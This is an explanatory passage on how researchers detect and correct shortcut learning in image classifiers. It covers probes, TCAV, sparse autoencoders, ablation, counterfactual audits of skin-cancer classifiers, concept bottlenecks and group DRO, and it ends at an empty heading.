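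On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for the network to give its original answer with 99% confidence. One type of network classified 92.5% of test pictures correctly, whether they were complete or reduced to their best 5% of pixels. With 5% chosen at random, it scored 10%, which is chance. To people, the reduced pictures looked like scattered dots, with no recognisable part of an object. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network classifies with high confidence from pixels in which a person sees nothing meaningful.

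The procedure chose pixels that preserved the network's answer, so the equal scores are less surprising than they look. Carter's team therefore trained new networks on only the reduced images. These networks were almost as accurate on reduced test images as ordinary networks are on complete ones. The team concluded that the scattered pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

This test also has a weakness, because the surviving pixels depend on the class that the first network predicted for each picture, and their arrangement may reveal that class to the new network. Networks trained on complete pictures also classified poorly when given pixels selected with another network. One network classified its own reduced pictures with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. In one case, pixels clustered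 along the bottom edge only because of how the procedure broke ties.

Even a perfectly fair selection would show only that the pixels are sufficient when the rest of the picture is blank. The network may use the whole animal when the whole animal is visible. Testing whether the scattered pixels are necessary would require masking them and leaving everything else in place.

### Searching for suspects automatically

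To use background swaps or cue conflicts, someone must first suspect a particular cue. A program can instead hide many objects in turn and report which ones affect the classifier's answer. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, did this with photographs in which people had already outlined every object. For example, 63% of the time, hiding the people changed a network's answer about whether a tennis racket was present. A person still has to judge whether such a link is spurious, and the search covers only objects that someone has outlined.

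*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another method, Meaningful Perturbations, which needs no outlines. It adjusts a mask step by step to find the region that lowers the score most when blurred. In one picture, blurring the spoon lowered the score for "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the sauce did. The result looks like a heat map, but it comes from running the network on blurred pictures.

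The test can also be done without editing images. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) extracts candidate features from inside a network and searches the web for real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet networks still predicted the absent object, although some of the photographs showed another animal from ImageNet's list, such as bees on a feeder. Such photographs have no pasted edges or blurred patches, but they differ from pictures of the object in many ways at once, so the evidence comes from finding the same mistake in many of them.

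### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

None of these methods suits a feature without a clear location, such as uneven colour, which nobody can cut out and paste elsewhere. A heat map may highlight a mole without showing whether the network responded to its colour, border or pattern. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* makes this point about tissue slides and warns that people tend to read such maps as confirming what they already believe.

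A counterfactual image is a picture in which one feature has been changed and the rest kept the same. A generative model, a network that produces pictures, can make candidates by searching for a small, realistic change that alters the classifier's answer. People then describe what changed.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless look-alikes. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm is also academic, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller reproduction of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 pictures certain to be new to all of them.

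The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two collections: 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Training penalised a generator in three ways:

total penalty = realism + 3 × restoration + target

The realism penalty was high if a second network could tell the altered picture from a real one. The target penalty was high if the classifier's score for the altered picture was far from a chosen value, such as 0.05 for "benign" or 0.95 for "malignant". The restoration penalty was high if the generator could not turn the altered picture back into the original, which discouraged needless changes. The researchers had to use their judgement to set the weight of this last penalty. Earlier work had suggested 100, but they reduced it to 3 so that the changes would be large enough to see.

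They also corrected a fault in the earlier method, which had compared altered pictures only with real pictures that the classifier had scored the same. If those real pictures happened to contain more hair, training pushed the generator to add hair even when the classifier ignored hair. The new version compared altered pictures with real pictures of every kind, so training pushed the generator to change a feature only if that helped to move the score.

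Each original produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. The researchers discarded pairs that did not have the intended effect on the classifier or had visible faults. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. The main findings were:

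| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, with one exception | Dermatologists use it in the same way |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it in the same way |
| Irregular network of pigment | Influenced DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | An accepted sign of melanoma |
| Bluish-white veil over the mole | Influenced some, especially SIIM-ISIC | An accepted sign of melanoma |
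| Redness | Direction varied | Occurs with melanoma and with harmless look-alikes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction varied | May reflect age or sun exposure, but in no established guideline |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | May indicate where on the body the mole is |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May indicate location, age or sun exposure |
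| Pink tint or other lighting effects | Direction varied | Almost certainly irrelevant |

Darker pigment was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Darker moles counted as more malignant, except when ModelDerm classified dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. There, it treated darker moles as more benign. All five classifiers used some medically sound evidence and some that was at best doubtful.

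The features in the middle of the table are harder to judge than the snow behind a wolf. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, so spots on the surrounding skin may be relevant evidence. Hair might only reflect how the pictures were collected. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggested that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit some of the results for clinical photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair usually had the opposite effect.

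The counterfactual images also helped to explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless mole as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. It misclassified another partly because the surrounding skin lacked grooves. A test score counts both errors equally, although only the second involved evidence that a doctor would reject. Scanoma's assessments of the paired images also matched the dermatologists' more closely than any other classifier's did, although other classifiers were more accurate.

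To check the method, DeGrave and colleagues used a formula instead of a generator to shift only the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, then ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's score, by up to 0.17 on average, and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactual images had suggested. This is good evidence that colour affects the classifiers' scores, so a different lamp or camera setting could affect a diagnosis. No comparable tool could add or remove an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the mole, so most of the other findings rest on the generated images. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), also singles out skin texture and colour balance as undesirable features.

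How often the dermatologists noted a feature does not measure how much it influences the classifier's score. They might miss a faint change that moves the score a lot, and a generator might often make a conspicuous change that has little effect on it.

### Unnatural pictures and tangled changes

Edits such as adding a grey patch, pasting in a sharp edge or blanking 95% of a picture can change a network's answer just because the result is unlike anything in the training data. Cutting and pasting alone made one ResNet-50 lose 13.9 points. Image generators have reduced this problem. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* found that eye specialists could hardly tell its generated images from real ones.

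A realistic altered image may differ from the original in more than one way. In the skin-cancer audit, the "malignant" versions often had darker surrounding skin, especially those made for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. A patient with darker skin, dimmer light or a different camera setting would each produce that difference. The generator does not separate these causes, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which one the classifiers responded to. Each possibility is worrying because cameras often reproduce dark skin less well, but a developer would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

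*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares classifiers by altering a face until one classifier changes its answer, then checking whether a classifier for a different attribute changes its answer too. If both answers change, the classifiers probably share a feature. In its tests, classifiers trained on correlated attributes did not always share features, and some trained on uncorrelated attributes did. A developer therefore can't predict a network's shortcuts just by listing the correlations in its training data.

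Most edits test only what someone already suspects. The audit was less limited because the dermatologists could write down any difference they noticed, but they still had to be able to see and describe it. They would probably have missed the compression traces that networks can detect in ordinary photographs. The audit also covered only realistic skin images, so it provides little evidence about rare objects such as a plaster next to the mole.

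### Deleting a cue

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports that image classifiers keep using a visual cue after it is removed inside the network, when the network has already processed a picture containing it. This result doesn't undermine experiments that delete a cue, such as snow, from the picture before the network processes it.

The researchers used Waterbirds and a similar collection of cars. They ran a network on each picture twice, once with the misleading cue and once without it, and kept only the pictures where deleting the cue clearly lowered the score for the original answer. By design, then, deletion from the picture worked in every case they studied. They next went back to the run with the cue and, at one layer at a time, replaced the network's internal numbers at the cue's location with those from the run without it. They measured how much of the cue's effect this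 undid:

share undone = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 3 without it. A replacement in an early layer that lowers the score to 3.5 has undone 90% of the effect, while one in a late layer that lowers it only to 7.5 has undone 10%. In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, the share undone became small and stayed small, typically from about three-fifths of the way through the network. By then, information about the water behind a bird has also reached the positions that represent the bird, so replacing only the background's positions undoes little of the effect.

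Deleting a cue from the picture is therefore still a valid way to test whether the answer depends on that cue. The test does not show where in the network the cue has its effect, or whether repairing the network in one place would remove that effect. Because Wang and Lu selected pictures in which the cue mattered, their percentages do not measure how often classifiers rely on backgrounds.

One of their comparisons also suggests that the method of deletion matters. They erased the background from Waterbirds test pictures with an editing program and compared the network's answers with those for reference pictures, whose background the dataset's own software had removed or replaced. The difference was still 36% as large as the difference between the answers for the original and reference pictures. A likely explanation is that the two methods left different content where the background had been,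 and the network responded to that content. Someone who deletes a cue can check for this by filling the gap in several ways and seeing whether the answer changes each time.

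## What can be learned from inside the network?

Researchers can't edit a patient's age out of a chest X-ray the way they can edit snow out of a photograph, because age affects the bones, heart and lungs at once. If they have access to the network, they can instead look for age in its activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given picture. Finding age there does not show that the network uses it, because a network can compute information that has no effect on its answer.

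### Information that is present but unused

Take an invented network with two units in its last layer before the output. The activation *a* is high when the picture contains an animal shaped like a wolf, and *s* is high when it contains snow. The network calculates:

wolf score = 2a + ws

Here w is the weight on the snow unit. If w is 3, snow raises the score more than the animal does. If w is 0, snow has no effect on the score. The activations are the same either way, so someone who examined only the activations would find snow equally easy to detect in both networks.

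An unused feature can persist because training changes the weights only to reduce errors, and a feature that doesn't affect the answer causes no errors. The network may also need the feature for another purpose. If it recognises ski slopes as well as wolves, it can use the snow unit for ski slopes even when w is 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that language models also encode linguistic properties their task does not require. Similarly, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

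The distinction between what a network encodes and what it uses matters for trust because a hospital might reject a sound network after learning that it encodes age. Intrinsic trust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, requires understanding how the network reaches its answers, and a list of what it encodes does not provide that. Removing all information about age could also do harm, since age is relevant to many diseases.

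### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's activations without changing the network's weights. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in the NIH chest X-rays. They then trained a probe to predict each patient's age from the last layer before the output.

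The probe's age predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for every patient and 6.4 years for a network trained from the start to predict age. The activations therefore contained some information about age, although nobody had trained the network to find it. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that linear probes can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's internal representations.

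Brown and colleagues point out that a network must encode an attribute to use it as a shortcut, but that encoding it does not prove the network uses it that way. A probe that does not find the attribute is therefore mildly reassuring, though a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, the method that helped some participants in the dog breed study to distrust a faulty classifier, adds a test of influence to a probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, begin with a set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The direction that leads most directly from "random" to "stripes" is the concept activation vector. TCAV then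 calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class, such as "zebra":

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h is the calculation the rest of the network uses to turn them into the class score. ∇h is the gradient of that score, with one number for each activation, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In the invented wolf network, the snow direction is (0, 1) and the gradient is (2, w), so the concept sensitivity S is w. S is 3 for the network that uses snow and 0 for the one that ignores it, although a probe would do equally well on both.

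The TCAV score for a class is the share of its pictures for which S is positive. The score does not depend on the size of S, so a network with a snow weight of 0.001 would get the same perfect score as one with a weight of 3. Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the set is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a misleading result that dots were important for recognising zebras.

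One test of TCAV used four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. The captions were always correct for one network and increasingly often random for the others. Removing the captions from the test pictures showed how much each network had relied on them. All four networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, but for cucumbers some relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. Fifty people who looked at heat maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

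Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades eye damage caused by diabetes from 0 to 4. For level 1 (mild damage), the score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2 (moderate damage). The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would want it to give these aneurysms less importance at level 1.

The user still has to choose the concept and find pictures that show it and nothing else. A vector made from pictures of "CEOs" ranked pinstripes as the most CEO-like striped pattern, probably because of the suits in those pictures. Similarly, if all the example pictures of snow are also bright, the "snow" vector will partly measure brightness.

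### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a named concept to start with. It addresses the problem that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as car wheels and cat faces, which makes the unit hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. One common version works in two steps:

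z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the original list of activations. E and D are tables of learned weights, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so each z describes the activations with at most k features. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used a related design to expand 768 activations into 49,152 possible features. A person then names each feature after looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly.

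*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) named about 6,600 features this way across three vision transformers. Sixteen people from outside the field rated features and single units without knowing which was which, and found the features easier to interpret at every layer. The researchers then looked for shortcuts in seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to them. For each class, they took one picture containing the misleading cue and traced the three most important features in each layer. The network's final "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is a misleading cue because it often appears on freight cars in ImageNet but does not define them.

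### Removing a feature

So far, the name "graffiti" is an interpretation, and the feature's importance is an estimate based on gradients. Researchers can test that estimate directly by ablation: they set the feature to zero or to a typical value, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare its answers with and without the change.

When the researchers ablated the misleading features, the network became better at telling real members of a class from pictures that showed only the misleading cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A rival method that analyses every training picture in a class reached 0.917, which the researchers treat as the upper limit. Removing one feature, found in one picture, achieved about four-fifths of the gain possible under that limit.

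This is good evidence that the network used the features and that they affected more pictures than the ones in which the researchers found them. It is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown shortcuts, because the researchers already knew which classes had a shortcut and chose pictures that contained it.

Joseph and colleagues had less success with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They used the background labels to select features more active for one background than the other, then set them to zero in one layer of CLIP at a time. In the best layer, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. It reached 36.6% when they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The same approach worked better against misleading words written on pictures, raising accuracy on one of three test collections from 54% to 79%.

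The gain on Waterbirds may have been small because the selected features captured only part of the background, or because CLIP misclassifies these birds for some other reason. Ablation worked best in fairly early layers for backgrounds and in later layers for hair colour, so Joseph and colleagues suspect that information about backgrounds mixes with other information as it passes through the network.

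A large fall in accuracy after an ablation can also mislead, because the ablation may have damaged the network rather than removed a feature it depended on. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that suppressing a misleading feature too strongly changed which group the model did worst on and eventually corrupted the model.

A further difficulty is that the effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the network responds as well as on what the removed part did. Hu and colleagues describe this problem using zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The brief silencing apparently disturbs other regions that the song depends on. In artificial networks, when researchers remove a component from a language model, later components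 sometimes make up for part of the loss.

### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing for features such as age, which are spread through the whole image and may be medically relevant. They train many networks that encode age to different degrees, rather than removing it from a finished network, and check whether the networks' errors differ too.

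The researchers gave each network a second output that predicted age from the same internal layers as the diagnosis. During training, a multiplier controlled how errors in predicting age affected those layers. A positive multiplier made the layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one made them encode it less. The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each, and used a probe to measure how strongly each network encoded age. They also measured how steeply each network's rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age, and called the average steepness "separation". A separation of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age.

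If networks that encode age more strongly also have more uneven errors, Brown and colleagues conclude that training produced a shortcut. They repeated the test after removing some patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between patients with and without effusion:

| Training data | Age gap | Average AUC | Correlation between the probe's error and separation |
|---|---|---|---|
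| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A larger probe error means that the network encodes age less strongly, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut. This negative correlation was weak but statistically significant in the original data, strong in the biased data and absent in the balanced data. The biased data also gave the highest AUC, as expected if age had become a useful clue.

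The probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because networks that encoded age about equally well differed greatly in how much their performance varied with age. Among networks with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training on biased data.

In a second X-ray task, detecting an enlarged heart, errors were more uneven in networks that encoded the patient's race more strongly. Some networks were as accurate as the ordinary version and had less uneven errors, so using race brought no clear benefit.

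The result for acne was different. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions. The network encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but the correlation, −0.18, was not significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut probably caused the uneven errors. For example, acne may look different in older patients, or their labels may be less reliable. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that was taken as a sign of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the evidence that the two cases differ is weak.

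The test defines a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes errors more uneven without considerably improving performance. It applies to a training method and does not measure how much a particular network relies on age. In the original X-ray data, networks that encoded age less had slightly more even errors but were less accurate overall, so someone still has to decide whether more even errors justify the loss of accuracy.

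### A neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male"

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of a model's internal workings could be used alongside test scores to evaluate it, but only if they meet three standards. The explanations must be falsifiable, so that a specific test could prove them wrong. They must be reproducible, which means that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and that the explanations still hold for unfamiliar inputs. They must also predict how the model will behave in untested conditions.

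Their main example is a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. English leaves the doctor's gender open, but Spanish requires a choice, and the program writes the masculine "el doctor". A researcher wants to know whether it did so because the person is a doctor. In the imagined training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The researcher finds a neuron, or unit, that causes the program to write "el" and is active in every training sentence about a doctor.

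The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the program infers gender from profession and is biased. Or it might detect that a person is male, which a translator into Spanish needs to know. In sentences like those in the training data, the neuron behaves identically under both readings. Ablating it would not help either, because "el" would disappear in both cases. The researcher needs sentences in which the two readings predict different things:

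| The sentence is about | If the neuron means "doctor" | If it means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| A man who is a doctor | Active | Active |
| A woman who is a doctor | Active | Inactive |
| A man who is a nurse | Inactive | Active |
| A woman who is a nurse | Inactive | Inactive |

If the neuron is active for all of the first three rows, neither reading is right. Even a clear result for "male" would not rule out a problem elsewhere in the program. If the neuron is active for a doctor whose gender the sentence doesn't give, an earlier part of the network may have inferred the gender from the profession.

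A unit in an image classifier that is active for every wolf on snow could be detecting the wolf or the snow. To find out which, we need to test it on wolves on grass and huskies on snow.

The claim about graffiti meets these standards fairly well. It was falsifiable, because the ablation could have left the network's answers unchanged. It also implies that graffiti without a freight car will raise the "freight car" score, which a developer can check with new pictures. It is less certain whether a second autoencoder, trained separately, would produce the same feature.

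Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and find that none meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible because the features they produce depend on their training data. In one case, a feature linked to a language model's refusals in chat-style text did not carry over to ordinary web text. They rate models designed to reason through named concepts as falsifiable but not predictive. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and draw mostly on work with language models.

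Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a mechanism found in one model can be expected to appear in another. He compared language models of four sizes, with nine random starts for each, and looked for components that attend to the previous word or part of a word. These appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, but their position in the network varied much more. A developer who retrains a classifier should therefore search again for a feature such as graffiti rather than assume it will be in the same place.

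### Matching the claim to the evidence

In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that many claims about mechanisms go wrong because researchers have evidence for one kind of claim and make another. They use a ladder of three kinds of question developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the wolf classifier, it looks like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable evidence |
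|---|---|---|
| Association | Snow is readable from the activations | A probe |
| Intervention | Changing the snow feature changes the answers to these pictures on average | Ablation on a set of pictures |
| Counterfactual | This picture would have received a different answer without the snow feature | The same picture, with only that feature changed |

Evidence for one claim in the table does not establish the claims below it. Training a sparse autoencoder shows that its features can reconstruct the network's activations with only a few active at a time. A different set of features might do this equally well, so training alone does not show that the features are the concepts the network works with, as users of sparse autoencoders often want to say. If ablating a component changes a model's behaviour on the tested inputs, the component affects behaviour on those inputs, but other mechanisms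 may also be involved, and the effect may differ on new inputs.

Even the right kind of experiment may not give a single answer. Joshi and colleagues note that the analysis cannot separate two properties that always change together in the data. This is why testing more sentences about male doctors cannot establish what the neuron means.

They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. With an image classifier, a researcher can run the same picture twice and change only the chosen activations the second time. The researcher still has to show that the change removed only the snow, as with an edited photograph. Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Ablation might show that the "graffiti" feature matters even if it detects brightly painted metal. To find out which it detects, researchers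 would have to work out what each interpretation predicts for later layers and for new pictures, then test those predictions.

### Do explanations leave out the exceptions?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against giving it high priority. The weights of an advanced AI model can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far simpler model would have been enough. Much of the model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation has to leave these cases out, even though they are often the dangerous ones.

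Suppose a short account of how an X-ray network works correctly predicts the network's answers for 9,900 of 10,000 patients. Suppose also that the network makes 50 dangerous mistakes, 40 of them among the 100 patients for whom the account's prediction is wrong. A doctor who relies on the account can foresee at most ten of the dangerous mistakes.

Real measures of faithfulness have the same weakness. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the selected features accounted for about 94% of one network's class score, averaged over 1,500 ImageNet pictures and over selections of different sizes. A user cannot tell from this average whether the remaining 6% or so is spread over all the pictures or concentrated in a few unusual ones.

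Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after they had, among other disappointing results, done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Another DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in a large language model, but those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. However, the essay wrongly treats the failure of guided backpropagation on networks with random weights as a failure of heat maps in general.

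One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. The ablation gave a clear answer about whether the network uses graffiti to recognise freight cars, and nobody had to describe the rest of the network to get it. Defenders can add that ordinary test sets miss rare cases too. Lee and colleagues accept that present methods fall short, but hope that better ones will suggest where a model is likely to fail, so that developers can build tests for those cases. For instance, a developer who found a feature for graffiti would know to collect pictures of painted walls and buses.

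The two sides also disagree less about looking inside networks than the title of the AI Frontiers essay suggests. The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. TCAV and shortcut testing already work with the activity of a whole layer, so the essay's objection applies more directly to attempts to trace individual features from layer to layer. Hu and colleagues would choose the level of analysis by experiment, because researchers have found mechanisms that stay the same across models even when the components that carry them out differ.

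These replies support specific, tested claims about a network, but not the broader claim that a network is safe because researchers have explained how it works. After the researchers removed the misleading features from the vision transformer, it still ranked a picture with only the misleading cue above a real member of the class about one time in ten (an AUC of 0.904).

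## Can a classifier be built or retrained to use the right evidence?

A developer who finds a shortcut can retrain the network to stop using it, or build a classifier whose steps people can read. These options give users different reasons to trust the classifier. Retraining may raise worst-group accuracy without making the network easier to understand, while a readable model lets people see part of its process even if that accuracy stays the same.

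### Models with readable steps

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. A network scores a list of named concepts in the picture, and a second, usually simple, model predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify birds by features such as wing colour. For wolves and huskies, the second stage might be:

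wolf score = 2 × (long legs) − 2 × (curled tail) − 3 × (blue eyes)

Snow is not on the list of concepts, so it has no weight of its own. If the model wrongly scores the tail as curled, a user can set that concept to zero and get a new answer.

The formula gives the user grounds for intrinsic trust in the second stage. But the first stage is still an ordinary network, which might detect "long legs" partly from snow. Someone also has to choose the concepts and label them in the training pictures.

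The concept scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage scores "curled tail" at 0.02 for wolves on snow and 0.04 for wolves on grass. A reader would take both scores to mean "no", but the second stage can use the difference to tell snow from grass, in which case its weight for "curled tail" partly reflects the background.

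*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with a model that scored handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used the scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Neither concept was true of any of these other digits, so the scores should have been useless, yet the predictions were better than chance. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences between scores that made this possible, but it can also lower accuracy.

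Prototype models compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a network to learn a set of these prototypes for each class. The network measures how similar each prototype is to the best-matching patch of the new picture, then adds up the weighted similarities to score the class. If one of the wolf prototypes is a patch of snow, a user can see it and object. But the network measures similarity with its own activations, so two patches that look alike to a person may match for a reason the person can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, could change the similarity scores considerably.

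Cynthia Rudin gives the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot match it completely, because if it did, the original model would be unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users can't fully trust either the explanation or the model. A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not what the network does with it. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. When many models fit the data about equally well, she expects at least one of them to be readable, so she thinks developers in medicine or criminal justice should look for it before they use an opaque one.

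The claim about accuracy is most convincing for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as a patient's age. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so an image model needs a network to produce its concepts or prototypes. A version of Rudin's own objection also applies to concept bottlenecks, because leakage means that the formula the user reads may misdescribe what the model computes.

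### Penalising the use of marked pixels

A developer who knows which parts of a picture are irrelevant can include that knowledge in training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σ [A × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂x]² + λ₂ Σ (weight)²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last discourages large weights. In the middle term, x is the value of one pixel, pₖ is the network's probability for class k, and A is 1 if someone has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The term grows when a small change in a marked pixel would change the network's probabilities. The number λ₁ sets how much the middle term counts.

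Suppose a two-class network gives a picture a wolf probability of 0.9, and brightening one snow pixel raises the log-odds of wolf by 0.5 per unit of brightness. The derivative is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 0.5 = −0.4, so this pixel adds 0.16λ₁ to the loss if someone has marked it. An unmarked pixel, such as one on the wolf, adds nothing, however strongly the network responds to it.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in the test pictures it was random. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training pictures but 55% on the test pictures. A network trained with the penalty, with the squares marked as irrelevant, scored 96% on the test pictures, the same as a network of the same design scored on digits without squares.

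Not every picture has to be marked. In a task with tiny coloured pictures, two rules worked equally well, and the network always learned the one about the corners. Penalising the network for using the corners made it learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked pictures, 5% of the total. When every training step included marked pictures, 50 were enough.

They also proposed a method for developers who don't know which pixels to mark. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces several classifiers that rely on different evidence, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy, but some later ones used the squares again.

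### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is the training method that Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds to test. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over the network's weights, the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_G

Here L₁ is the average loss in the first group, and G is the number of groups. In the cow and camel example above, ordinary training favors the background rule because that rule has the lower average error, while group DRO favors the shape rule because the background rule is always wrong in its worst group.

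Training on only one group at each step is unstable, so the method uses all the groups and gives each a weight that grows while its loss is high. A large network can still memorise the few exceptions, as the ordinary Waterbirds network did, and their loss then falls to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong penalties on large network weights or with early stopping. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

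Group DRO needs a record of the misleading cue for every training picture. It gives users reason to expect better performance in the recorded groups, but it doesn't show which features the network uses.

### Retraining only the last layer

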